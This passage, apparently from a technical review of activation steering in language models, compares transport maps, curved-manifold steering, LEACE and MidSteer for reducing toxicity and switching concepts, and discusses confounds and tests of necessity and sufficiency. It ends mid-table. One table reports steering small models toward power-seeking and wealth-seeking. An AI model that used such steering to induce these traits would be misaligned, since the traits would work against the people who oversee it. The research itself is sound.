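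Across three random starting points for the clustering, the selective map with 32 clusters left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the difference of means in Gemma at strength 3, and 51% to 61% less in Granite. In Gemma, the difference of means left 50 toxic continuations out of 3,000 and the selective map left 26. In Granite, they left 128 and 30. The selective map also left less toxicity than the difference of means when the models' weights were compressed to eight or four bits.

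At equal strength, the selective map made the text somewhat less fluent than the difference of means did, with 17% higher perplexity in Granite. But the difference of means needed a strength of about 3.7 in Gemma and 4.4 in Granite to remove as much toxicity, and at those strengths it made the text less fluent than the selective map did.

The results vary with the toxicity classifier. The main classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps, so the maps may remove exactly what it detects. With two classifiers trained on other data, the advantage held in Granite. In Gemma, it held only at strength 3 with one of them, and the other showed no significant difference. Makarov also chose the settings partly from trial runs on the prompts he used for the final test.

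Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from treating tokens differently. The nearly constant map moves all tokens almost alike, but it left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means at strength 3. Its shift is 4% to 10% longer along the difference of means and points in a slightly different direction. The selective map was significantly better than this map in Granite but not in Gemma. Even the Granite result does not isolate a cause, because the two maps differ both in how quickly the weights fall with distance and in whether they account for cluster size. Makarov did not test a single vector equal to the selective map's average shift. If that vector worked just as well, the clusters would matter only as a way of finding a better direction.

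At strength 1, an activation that follows its own cluster's displacement arrives near the paired target cluster. The selective map's advantage at that strength was only 4% in Gemma and 6% in Granite, and neither figure was significant. The large gains came at strength 3, which overshoots the target, as it does with the difference of means. Those gains are therefore weak evidence that the text becomes harmless because the activation reaches a non-toxic cluster.

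The transport plan matters once the weights are selective. When the plan was blurred as strongly as in the CHaRS code, with nothing else changed, the selective map produced repeated fragments and off-topic text at strength 3. Under a blurred plan, every cluster's displacement points toward nearly the same place, so clusters on opposite sides of the source distribution move toward each other. This may remove differences between tokens that the model needs. However, Makarov compared the sharp plan only with blurred ones, so sending each cluster to the nearest target cluster might work as well as optimal transport.

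### Regions that follow a curve

More clusters can approximate a curved region, but they divide it into separate pieces and lose the order along it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations across questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop. The researchers then drew a closed curve through them, working in the 64 directions along which the activations varied most.

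They did the same for the model's outputs. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some to Thursday and Saturday, so the output probabilities for the seven days also form a loop. Distances along the two loops were almost proportional, with a correlation of 0.99.

To test whether the curve matters for behaviour, Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one day's average to another's, either in a straight line or along the curve. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on the path and recorded the output. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of some straight paths in the four tasks they tested, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer from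 the sequence.

For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes within 0.22 of the centre. Its halfway point is 0.81 from Wednesday and Thursday, 0.97 from Tuesday and Friday, and 1.22 from Sunday. This point is not close to any day, and the model rarely produces activations like it on ordinary questions about weekdays.

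The researchers repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. They also ran it in reverse, choosing a path along the curve of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The table shows both results. The first two columns measure how far the outputs strayed from the natural ones over the whole path, so lower is better. The last two measure how closely a path followed the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

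| Task | Output distance, straight path | Output distance, curved path | Match to curve, straight path | Match to curve, path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The reverse search is the more informative test of whether the region matters. Many different activations might produce the same output, so the search could have ended far from the natural ones. It mostly ended near the curve, though less so for ages. This is less surprising given that the search was limited to 32 directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and that layer 28 is late in the model's 32 layers. The activation there may largely encode the answer the model is about to give, so the experiment reveals little about how the model worked it out.

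The experiment challenges the assumption that half of a mean shift gives a natural halfway state, but it doesn't show that a full shift fails. The straight and curved paths from Tuesday to Friday have the same endpoints and differ only in between, which corresponds to steering at partial strength.

The weekday circle also shows a limit of all class-to-class maps. Suppose a researcher wants to add three days to every answer. The source and target classes both contain all seven days equally often, so their distributions are the same and the optimal-transport map leaves every activation where it is. The desired map rotates the circle, and finding it requires information about which day should go to which.

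Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a two-dimensional region. They assigned an arbitrary word to each position on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model long sequences of words produced by a random walk on the grid. The average activations for the positions formed a curved sheet. Moving across the sheet in one direction changed the predicted horizontal position but left the vertical almost unchanged, and moving in the other direction did the reverse. Straight paths again caused jumps.

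A third example used a small video model that predicts how a car moves in a valley. Straight paths through activation space between two car positions produced blurred cars and then a sudden jump, while curved paths moved the car smoothly. The researchers computed the model's probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations, so those probabilities were bound to resemble the activation curve, but the predicted video frames are separate evidence.

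### Learning the curve without labels

The weekday method needs a label for every answer and an assumption about the order, such as that Sunday connects back to Monday. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They trained a neural network to place activations close together if they lead to similar output probabilities. A path that is short by this measure changes the output as little as possible along the way.

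They tested this on the same four tasks. Compared with the existing methods, the new paths kept the outputs 12 times closer to natural ones for weekdays and 2.4 times closer for months. For letters and ages, which have many more possible answers, the new paths gave less natural outputs.

Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Their method replaces all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the straight and curved paths change it only along 64 directions. Their training uses the model's outputs, so a natural sequence of outputs is also weaker evidence about the activation region than it was for Wurgaft and colleagues, who fitted their curve to activations alone.

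### Curveball steering

Behaviours such as power-seeking have no obvious sequence of intermediate values to fit a curve through. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by adding coordinates to the activation, made from products of the existing ones. A straight line in the enlarged space can correspond to a curve in the original one.

In the four-point example from the first section, the difference of means was zero. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for both points in one class, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for both points in the other, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the product is included as a coordinate, the class means differ, and their difference gives a direction to steer along.

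Listing all the products of thousands of coordinates would be impractical. Raval and colleagues use kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in the enlarged space from a simple function of each pair of activations, (x · y + γ)ᵖ, where p is 2 or 3. They then steer in four steps:

- Project the activation onto these main directions.
- Add a multiple of the difference between the class means there.
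- Convert the result back into an ordinary activation.
- Add back whatever part of the original activation the projection had lost.

The third step is only approximate because many points in the enlarged space do not correspond to any activation. In the example, steering (1, 1) toward the other class lowers the product to −1 but leaves the two original coordinates at 1. No activation has both properties, so the method produces an activation that approximates the steered point.

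Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on artificial data, placing two classes on patches of a sphere and varying its curvature. At low curvature, Curveball and ordinary steering performed about equally well. As curvature rose, ordinary steering pushed points further from the data. In the most curved cases, points moved by Curveball ended up about a third as far from the data as those moved by ordinary steering. Across all combinations of curvature and steering strength, Curveball came at least as close to the target class's mean as ordinary steering in 73% of cases.

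Part of this advantage may come from scale. The researchers increased the curvature by shrinking the sphere's radius from 100 to 0.5, but kept the same range of steering strengths. A straight step of fixed length overshoots a small sphere by more than a large one, even though both have the same shape. Scaling the steps to the sphere's size would separate the effects of scale and curvature.

Results in language models were mixed. For four behaviours, the researchers measured how much steering raised the probability of the matching answer to a two-choice question. For four traits, a language model rated free-form answers from 0 to 100, and the table gives the increase in the rating.

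| Behaviour or trait | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Willingness to be corrected | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
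| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on two-choice questions. On free-form answers, linear steering did better in four, Curveball did better in three, and one was a tie. In Phi, linear steering produced gains of under 3% on the two-choice questions but changed the free-form answers a great deal. Linear steering may have been poorly suited to the two-choice questions, which would exaggerate Curveball's advantage there.

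Raval and colleagues also estimated how curved the activations were for four behaviours by comparing straight-line distances with distances along a learned surface. The two distances often differed substantially, and the size of the difference varied by behaviour. This supports the idea that activation space is curved, but only the tests on artificial data varied the curvature while holding the rest of the problem fixed.

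### Trained maps and bridges

A neural network can learn a curved map directly. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) did this for image generators with a method called Conditioned Activation Transport. They wrote 2,300 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a small network to move each unsafe prompt's activation toward that of its safe partner. An optional second part of the training penalises changes to activations that are already safe. A gate can also restrict the map to activations near the unsafe region.

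On artificial two-dimensional data, the network could turn a crescent into a round cloud and move four clusters in different directions, two inward and two outward. The difference of means and Linear-AcT could do neither.

The advantage in real image generators was smaller. Without an intervention, the model Z-Image produced unsafe images for 78 of 230 test prompts. The trained map reduced this to 16 and the difference of means to 22, with almost the same match between harmless prompts and their images. Linear-AcT reduced it to 6, but the images matched their prompts much less well. The trained map's advantage was clearer in a second model, Infinity, which produced 11 unsafe images with the trained map and 28 with the difference of means. The researchers picked the best strength and gate for each method from these same results, so the exact differences are uncertain.

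The training objective also measures only how close each activation lands to its safe partner, not whether the distributions match. When the partner is hard to predict, the best guess is somewhere in the middle of the possibilities, so the moved activations may be less spread out than real safe ones. A trained map that works well therefore doesn't prove that the moved activations follow the target distribution.

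In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) use a Schrödinger bridge, a random process that starts at the source distribution, ends at the target distribution and otherwise stays as close as possible to Brownian motion, the random movement of a particle. They fit the bridge by solving a pairing problem much like the one in CHaRS, but they pair individual activations instead of cluster means. Activation lengths at a given layer vary by only a few per cent, so they treat the activations as points on a sphere and change only their direction.

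Steering then moves the activation in several small steps, each toward nearby target examples and away from nearby source examples, with weights that depend on the fitted pairing. The steps are smaller for activations that align with the desired behaviour before steering begins. A gate weakens or switches off the intervention for prompts unlike any in the training data.

Dalili and colleagues tested this method, COBRAS, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which are shown in the table. The truthfulness score combines how often answers are true with how often they are informative. Higher truthfulness and lower toxicity are better.

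| Method | Llama3.1-8B: truthfulness | Llama3.1-8B: toxicity | Mistral-7B: truthfulness | Mistral-7B: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.0 | 0.218 | 36.9 | 0.207 |
| Difference of means | 61.0 | 0.152 | 63.2 | 0.167 |
| Full affine map | 52.8 | 0.198 | 41.6 | 0.192 |
| Linear-AcT | 51.0 | 0.199 | 42.7 | 0.189 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 0.107 | 66.4 | 0.096 |

COBRAS had the best truthfulness score in all four models and the lowest toxicity in three. In the fourth, Falcon-7B, the difference of means gave lower toxicity but made the text far less fluent. The difference of means beat the full affine map on both measures in every model. Singh and colleagues found the opposite for toxicity in GPT-2 Large, so matching the covariance does not reliably help. The methods may also have moved activations by different distances, which could explain part of the ranking.

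Dalili and colleagues show that, in a limiting case, COBRAS moves activations in the direction that most increases the ratio of target density to source density. Unlike a transport map, it does not aim for the target distribution. If both classes were Gaussian with the same covariance Σ in Euclidean space, the direction in this limiting case would be Σ^(−1)d everywhere, even at the target mean, so other parts of the method have to limit how far an activation moves. The success of COBRAS shows that adapting the direction and distance of the move to each activation can improve steering, but it leaves open whether behaviour changes because the activations enter the target region.

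## What else a class-to-class map changes

Researchers often want to change one property of a text and leave the rest alone. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) stated the grammatical version of this aim, which is to change whether an activation marks a word as part of a relative clause and keep everything else in it. Two sets of labelled activations don't contain enough information to isolate one property like this. If toxic comments are also shorter than harmless ones and more often about politics, a map fitted to the two classes will change length and topic along with toxicity.

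### When toxic texts are also shorter

Suppose toxic comments average 10 words with a standard deviation of 2, and harmless comments average 20 words with a standard deviation of 6. Suppose also that one coordinate of the activation equals the number of words and is uncorrelated with the others. For a toxic comment of 14 words, the mean shift raises this coordinate to 24. The full affine map also triples its distance from the class mean, from 4 to 12, which gives 32. Both maps move the coordinate's average for toxic comments to the harmless average, and the full map also matches the spread.

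If a researcher selects comments so that both classes average 10 words, the mean shift does not change length. But if the standard deviations are still 2 and 6, Linear-AcT and the full map both change a length of 14 words to about 22. Matching the full distribution of lengths across the classes would fix this for Linear-AcT, but it would not be enough for the full map, which also depends on correlations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the second coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, yet the full map lowered it from 1 to 0.33 for the activation (1, 1).

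A perfect transport map would reproduce every difference between the classes that is present in their activations. A close match to the target distribution therefore doesn't show whether the map changed only toxicity. The more closely a map matches that distribution, the more carefully the researcher has to balance the classes.

Confounds affect steering in practice. Xenos and colleagues fitted a steering vector mostly to texts on one topic, and it scored 0.306. When they used topic labels to delete the vector's topic component, the score rose to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 that balanced data gave. The topic component therefore accounts for the whole loss from the skewed data. They did not fit Linear-AcT to the skewed data, and nobody seems to have tested whether maps that match more of the distribution carry over more of a planted confound.

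The output label can itself be a confound. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked a small Llama model whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered "entailment", even when the second statement said that Alice was married to herself. They took the difference between the average activations on successes and failures and added it at a late layer, which raised accuracy on the contradictions from 0% to 100%.

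The vector could have captured the answer "contradiction" rather than repaired the model's reasoning, because success on the contradictions correlated almost perfectly with giving that answer. To check, Yuan and Vlachos added the vector on problems the model already solved. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. When they instead extracted the direction from the main variation in the activations, accuracy fell similarly, to 44.2%. Tests on unrelated tasks such as trivia would have missed the problem, because the answers there are not "entailment" or "contradiction".

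### Which activation goes where

Unpaired samples would cause a second problem even if toxicity were the only difference between the classes. Most steering methods train on paired samples, as Braun notes. The transport maps described here mostly don't. Nothing in their data links a toxic comment about cooking to a harmless one about cooking, so the map pairs activations by distance.

Suppose toxic comments have the value 0 at one coordinate if they are about cooking and 2 if they are about football, while harmless comments have the values 5 and 3 respectively. Keeping the topics fixed would send 0 to 5 and 2 to 3, for a total squared distance of 26. The optimal-transport map instead matches the values by rank, sending 0 to 3 and 2 to 5, because this reduces the total to 18. It therefore maps toxic comments about cooking to harmless comments about football, and toxic comments about football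 to harmless comments about cooking. Comparing the moved values with the target distribution would not reveal the swap, because the two match exactly.

The same ambiguity affects affine maps. In the two-dimensional example, a map that flipped the sign of the second coordinate matched the same mean and covariance as the full map but sent individual activations to different places. If removing toxicity from a text reverses that coordinate, the flip is the correct map, and the map that moves activations the least is wrong. Which map moves them the least also depends on the units, because a different weighting of the coordinates would generally select a different matrix.

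The optimal-transport map is correct in some cases. If toxicity adds the same vector to every activation, the correct map and the optimal-transport map both subtract that vector. The two maps also match if the correct map is a matrix that only stretches or shrinks activations along perpendicular axes. But these are assumptions about how the model encodes toxicity, and unpaired samples can't confirm them. The phrase "minimally modified counterfactuals" is easy to misread, because Singh and colleagues minimise squared distance, which need not preserve the meaning of each text.

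Paired texts would show whether the map preserves the rest of a comment's content. A researcher could rewrite a few hundred toxic comments in harmless language, apply the map to the activations of the originals, and measure how close each result is to the activation of its own rewrite. If it is no closer to its own rewrite than to the rewrites of other comments, the map has changed the class without preserving the rest of the content.

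### Turning altered activations back into text

Because it is hard to tell from a vector what an intervention has changed, Avitan and colleagues turned the altered vectors back into text in the study of biographies mentioned earlier. They trained a language model to guess a biography from its vector. A second model then compared the vector of the guess with the intended vector and revised the text, over several rounds.

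In one example, the original biography of a male lawyer in Florida mentioned legal representation on a variety of issues. After Avitan and colleagues applied the full affine map from male to female, the text used "Ms." and listed employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. When they also added twice the difference of means, the text was about family law, including child custody.

They then checked which words became more or less common across about 14,500 biographies. Moving men's biographies toward women's made female names and pronouns more common, along with "maternal" and "domestic", and made "enterprise" and "hardware" rarer. In the other direction, "developer" and "managers" became more common and "classrooms" became rarer. The map wasn't designed to change anyone's job, but jobs and gender are correlated in the data.

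Some of these changes may come from the conversion to text, which altered numbers and place names and paraphrased sentences even without an intervention. A profession classifier scored 86.4% when trained on the original biographies and 81.5% on reconstructed ones, so reconstruction alone loses some information about people's work. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared altered texts with reconstructions instead of originals, which removes errors common to both. This comparison doesn't rule out that the conversion fills gaps with typical details. For example, it may add words that are common in women's biographies when given a vector that clearly indicates a woman.

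They also tried LEACE, which makes the class means equal without moving either class onto the other. After this intervention, readers judged the gender to be unclear in only 8% of the originally female biographies. The share they judged to be about men rose from 11% to 66%, and the share about women fell from 85% to 26%. An activation between two classes therefore does not necessarily correspond to a text that is ambiguous between them.

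### Controlling only the covariance with the label

LEACE belongs to a family of methods with a different aim from matching distributions. These methods constrain only the covariance between the activations and the label, and otherwise change the activations as little as possible. Let z be 1 for one class and 0 for the other. *LEACE* (2023) sets the constraint

Cov(T(h), z) = 0

and looks for the affine map that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared distance, averaged over both classes. The paper proves that the constraint holds exactly when the class means are equal.

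With two classes, the solution takes a simple form. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of all the activations together, d the difference of means, and u = Σ^(−1)d. Then

T(h) = h − (⟨h − μ, u⟩ / ⟨d, u⟩) d.

Every activation moves along d, by a distance that depends on its component along u. The two directions usually differ because u depends on how the coordinates vary together.

For example, suppose two equally common classes have means (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The formula then gives T(h₁, h₂) = (0.8h₂, h₂), which replaces the first coordinate with its predicted value given the second and leaves the second unchanged. This moves the activation (1, 1) to (0.8, 1), whereas removing its component along d would move it to (0, 1). Both operations equate the class means, but LEACE moves activations by a mean squared distance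 of 1.36, compared with 2 for ordinary removal.

When μ is zero and Σ is the identity matrix, u equals d and the formula reduces to ordinary removal, which subtracts the component along d. *LEACE* also proves that the same map is optimal for every weighting of the coordinates that comes from an inner product. The map therefore does not depend on the choice of units, unlike the covariance-matching map that moves activations least.

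Gaintseva and colleagues extended this approach from erasing a concept to switching it. Their first method, LEACE-Switch, reverses the covariance:

Cov(T(h), z) = −Cov(h, z).

The solution is the LEACE formula with twice the displacement. It reduces to ordinary reflection under the same two conditions. If the classes are equally common, their means swap. LEACE-Switch therefore makes harmless activations more toxic and toxic ones less toxic. It also requires every activation to belong to one of the two classes, which is clearly not the case for "horse" and "motorcycle".

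Their second method, MidSteer, uses two labels. Let z₁ mark texts about the source concept and z₂ texts about the target concept, with other texts in neither group. Write c₁ and c₂ for the covariances of the activations with z₁ and z₂. MidSteer requires that Cov(T(h), z₁) = c₂. For one pair of concepts, the optimal affine map is

T(h) = h + (⟨h − μ, u⟩ / ⟨c₁, u⟩)(c₂ − c₁), where u = Σ^(−1)c₁.

If c₂ is zero, the formula gives LEACE. If the two concepts cover all the data, as "toxic" and "non-toxic" do, c₂ equals −c₁ and MidSteer is the same as LEACE-Switch. With other concepts, MidSteer can leave the target class almost unchanged if that class's activations, measured from the overall mean, have almost no component along u.

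MidSteer doesn't solve the problem of length, however. If the two concepts are equally common, its formula moves the mean of the source activations exactly to the mean of the target activations, as a mean shift does, so it also carries over any difference in average length. It does avoid copying the rest of the target distribution, including its spread of lengths.

### Horses, dogs and toxicity

Gaintseva and colleagues compared MidSteer with LEACE-Switch and ordinary reflection. They estimated each concept's covariance from 1,000 prompts and the overall covariance from 50,000, then intervened on the output of every attention module. In Llama-2-7B, they tried to switch horses to motorcycles, dogs to cats, and chihuahuas to muffins. For each concept, they used about 80 questions, such as "How to maintain a horse?", with ten answers each. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each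 answer expressed a concept.

The table gives ratings for the target concept at strength 3. In each cell, the first number comes from questions about the source concept and the second from questions about the target concept. Both should be high.

| Method | Horse to motorcycle | Dog to cat | Chihuahua to muffin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.1 / 9.7 | 0.2 / 9.7 | 0.0 / 9.7 |
| Reflection | 7.8 / 4.4 | 5.1 / 1.7 | 5.0 / 6.8 |
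| LEACE-Switch | 7.5 / 3.4 | 5.3 / 2.3 | 6.2 / 8.8 |
| MidSteer | 9.5 / 9.8 | 9.2 / 9.7 | 7.9 / 9.7 |

MidSteer switched the concepts more completely, without disrupting answers about the target. With the other two methods, questions about motorcycles often got answers about horses, as one would expect from methods that reverse the label in both directions.

MidSteer meets its constraint at strength 1 but had almost no effect on the text there. Answers to questions about horses scored 0.1 for motorcycles, as before, and answers about dogs scored 0.4 for cats. Switching the concept took two or three times the calculated change, possibly because the intervention altered only the attention outputs, while the rest of the activation still contained the original concept. In the image generator SDXL, strength 1 was enough to turn horses into motorcycles.

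High strengths also damaged related concepts. When MidSteer switched dogs to cats at strength 5, the wolf score of answers about wolves fell from 9.5 to 6.3, and their cat score was 3.9. Under reflection and LEACE-Switch, the wolf score stayed at 9.2. When MidSteer switched chihuahuas to muffins, the dog score of answers about dogs fell from 9.7 to 3.7. So a map that changes activations as little as possible in squared distance can still greatly change the meaning of related concepts.

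The results for toxicity were weaker. When switching toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B, MidSteer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 at strength 5, while LEACE-Switch reached 0.339 at best. Helpfulness did not rise with either method. In Qwen2.5-14B, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.265 to 0.245 at best, and LEACE-Switch reached 0.244. Toxicity rose and fell as the strength increased, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better.

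Gaintseva and colleagues discuss matching means and covariances as a separate objective but do not test it, so their results don't show whether MidSteer preserves unrelated properties better than a gated mean shift or the full affine map. Reflection is an easy baseline to beat on prompts about the target concept because it moves those activations by design, while a gated mean shift is meant to leave them unchanged.

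### When to match the whole class

Someone who wants a model to stop writing toxic text may not mind if its comments also get longer. Matching the whole class is reasonable here, because the aim is text like the harmless examples. It also suits artistic styles, where how features vary and combine may be part of the concept.

Matching the distribution can also capture differences that don't appear in the class means. If two classes have the same mean and differ only in spread or correlations, their activations have zero covariance with the label, so LEACE changes nothing and the MidSteer formula divides by zero. A covariance-matching map can still move one class toward the other.

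A smaller change is better when the question is what the model would have written if this particular text had not been toxic. The subject, length and style should then stay the same, and copying the target class's covariance adds unnecessary changes. A smaller change is also better when intervening on a model in everyday use, because most inputs are unrelated to the concept.

But a smaller change does not correct for flaws in the data. If toxic texts are shorter on average, the mean shift, the full map and MidSteer all treat part of that difference as toxicity. The formula can preserve length only if the researcher supplies information about it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a method of this kind, SPLINCE, which removes the covariance with one label and keeps the covariance with another, such as a label needed for a task. The paper also distinguishes between class means that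 are equal overall and class means that are equal within each group of a task. Toxic and harmless texts could have equal means overall but different means among short texts, as with the male and female nurses in the biographies.

### Balancing the data and checking the result

The most direct safeguard is to build the classes from minimal pairs, which are texts that differ only in the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this for emotion, with pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" for 100 subjects. Length, topic and grammar then have the same distribution in both classes, not just the same average. If the researcher keeps track of the pairs, they also know which activation each one should map to.

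However, such sentences are unlike most of the text a model processes or generates. Minimal pairs are also hard to produce for many concepts. *CausaLM* (2020) gives the example of rewriting a clinical note in a different writing style, which would change much of its wording. A toxic comment may have no harmless version with the same content, because removing the insult would remove the content too.

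For natural texts, the researcher can instead balance the classes by selecting toxic and harmless comments with the same mix of topics and lengths. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an age direction from prompts such as "young woman" and "old man" also changed the gender of the people in the images. The paper's remedy was to balance gender across the prompts and use only the tokens that express age. Balancing works only for properties the researcher has thought of. As the comment-length example showed, equal averages keep a mean shift from changing a property, but maps that match more than the mean can still change it.

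The comparison class also affects what the map changes. For steering text toward sport, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) considers contrasting sports articles with articles on all other topics or with business articles alone. The contrast with business gave features that interfered less with sentiment and style. A possible drawback is that a map away from business articles can remove features specific to business as well as add sport.

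After fitting the map, the researcher should measure properties that ought to stay the same, both in the activations and in the text. This check can miss side effects if the properties are poorly chosen. When Gaintseva and colleagues switched dogs to cats at strength 5, the score for legislators fell only from 8.9 to 8.5, while the score for wolves fell by more than three points. Testing only distant concepts would have made the intervention look precise. Yuan and Vlachos's experiment also suggests that the most useful tests are on inputs close to the concept, where a confound would have a visible effect.

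Another control would be to fit a map between two sets of harmless comments that differ only in length, by as much as the toxic and harmless classes do. If this map also reduces toxicity, some of the original effect probably came from length.

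## What a change in behaviour shows about a concept region

Suppose that a researcher has balanced the classes, fitted a map from toxic to non-toxic activations, and found that the model now writes less toxic text. Four premises together would support the conclusion that the toxic region drives toxic text:

1. The map puts toxic activations where non-toxic activations lie.
2. The model then behaves as it does on real non-toxic inputs.
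3. Control maps that change the activations just as much do not have this effect.
4. The change in behaviour runs through the computation that the model uses on ordinary inputs.

A fall in toxicity supports only part of premise 2. Premise 4 depends on whether the intervention activates pathways that ordinary inputs do not, which is the subject of the next section.

### Did the activations arrive, and did the behaviour follow?

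To test where the activations land, the researcher applies the map to activations from new toxic texts and compares the results with activations from new non-toxic texts. The researcher can start by comparing means and covariances, but a stricter test is to train a classifier to tell the mapped activations from real non-toxic ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the two distributions match as far as it can detect. If the map acts at several layers, the researcher has to repeat the test at each one with the earlier maps in place.

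Many of the successes described so far would fail such a test, because they needed strengths that moved the average activation well past the target mean.

The change in behaviour should also be compared with how the model behaves on real inputs from the target class. Suppose the model writes toxic text after 25% of toxic prompts and 1% of harmless ones. A map that lowers the 25% to 9% has closed two thirds of the gap. Lowering it to 0.2% may be more useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence about the region, because the model writes toxic text more often than that even after real harmless prompts.

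### Sufficiency and necessity

A region is *sufficient* for a behaviour if moving activations into it produces the behaviour. It is *necessary* if the behaviour disappears when activations move out of it, or when the researcher erases what sets the region apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that removing a feature suggests necessity only for the distribution of inputs tested, and that adding it suggests sufficiency only in the context tested.

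Mapping toxic activations to non-toxic ones tests whether the toxic region is necessary for toxic text. To test whether it is sufficient, the researcher has to run the reverse map on harmless prompts. An intervention can pass the first test just by turning the text into gibberish, which makes it less toxic. The second test is harder to pass by accident because random damage to the activations rarely produces a coherent insult.

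*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested both properties for the same direction. Che and Li asked chat models about films, songs, cities and basketball players, only some of which the models knew. The models declined to answer more often when they didn't know the subject. The direction was the difference between the average activations for known and unknown subjects at layer 15. Che and Li paired similar questions and copied the component along this direction from one activation to the other, so every value they inserted had occurred on a real question.

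Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 45 percentage points more often on unknown subjects than on known ones. Giving known subjects the "unknown" value reproduced 89% of this gap, but giving unknown subjects the "known" value removed only 7% of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the first change reproduced 27% of the gap and the second removed 61%.

Simple circuits could produce either pattern. If a model declines when any one of several signals marks a subject as unknown, changing one signal can make it decline, but removing one doesn't stop it because the others remain. If the model declines only when all the signals mark the subject as unknown, removing one stops it from declining, but adding one doesn't make it decline. Che and Li suggest that later components may have compensated for the removal in Llama, but they did not test this.

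A necessity test may also fail because of where the researcher intervened. Che and Li tested a direction linked to refusing instructions. Setting the activation's component along that direction to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while doing so at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points.

Parts of a network can also be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) tested which attention heads vision-language models need to judge spatial relations. The judgements depended on a limited set of heads, but only sets containing at least 71% of all heads scored above 0.5 for sufficiency, on a scale from 0 to 1.

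Researchers often blur this distinction when they describe their results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Papers commonly call a set of components "the" mechanism for a behaviour after showing only that changing them changes the output. Changing other components might have the same effect, and the model might not need any particular one.

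### Two imaginary models

Whether matching the covariance changes a model's behaviour depends on what the later layers compute. We usually don't know what they compute in a real model, so we consider two cases in which we can specify it.

In the first model, both classes have mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in each coordinate. The coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 in the source class and −0.8 in the target class. The later layers multiply the two coordinates and output "yes" if the product is positive. With these means and variances, the average product in each class equals the correlation.

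The difference of means is zero, so steering with it has no effect at any strength. The full affine map gives the source activations the target's covariance and changes the average product of their two coordinates from 0.8 to −0.8. If the activations are Gaussian, the share of "yes" answers falls from about 80% to about 20%, the same as for real target inputs. The map does not change every answer. For example, it sends (1, 1) to (0.33, 0.33), where the product is still positive.

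The difference of means fails here, but another fixed vector succeeds. Adding (1.26, −1.26) to every source activation also lowers the average product to −0.8, and about 21% of the answers are then "yes". We can't distinguish this vector from the full map by the answers, but we can by the activations, because the vector moves their mean 1.79 away from the target mean and doesn't change their spread. Steering can therefore succeed with a single vector even if the model doesn't read the concept from a single direction.

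The second model outputs "yes" whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1. The target mean is now (2, 0), with the same variances and correlations as before. With Gaussian activations, the output is "yes" for 16% of source inputs. The mean shift raises this to 84%, which is the rate for target inputs. The full map also gives 84%, because both maps give the first coordinate a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Matching the correlation changes individual mapped activations but not the share of "yes" outputs.

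Now suppose the first coordinate has a variance of only 0.25 in the target class. The mean shift still gives 84%, but the full map gives 98%. Matching the covariance helps here even though the model uses only one coordinate, so an improvement over the mean shift is not enough to show that the model uses correlations.

### Four possible results

A researcher who tests both the difference of means and a richer map can get one of four results. In the table, an intervention "works" if it moves the behaviour most of the way to the target's natural rate when applied at full length, without tuning its strength.

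| Difference of means | Richer map | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
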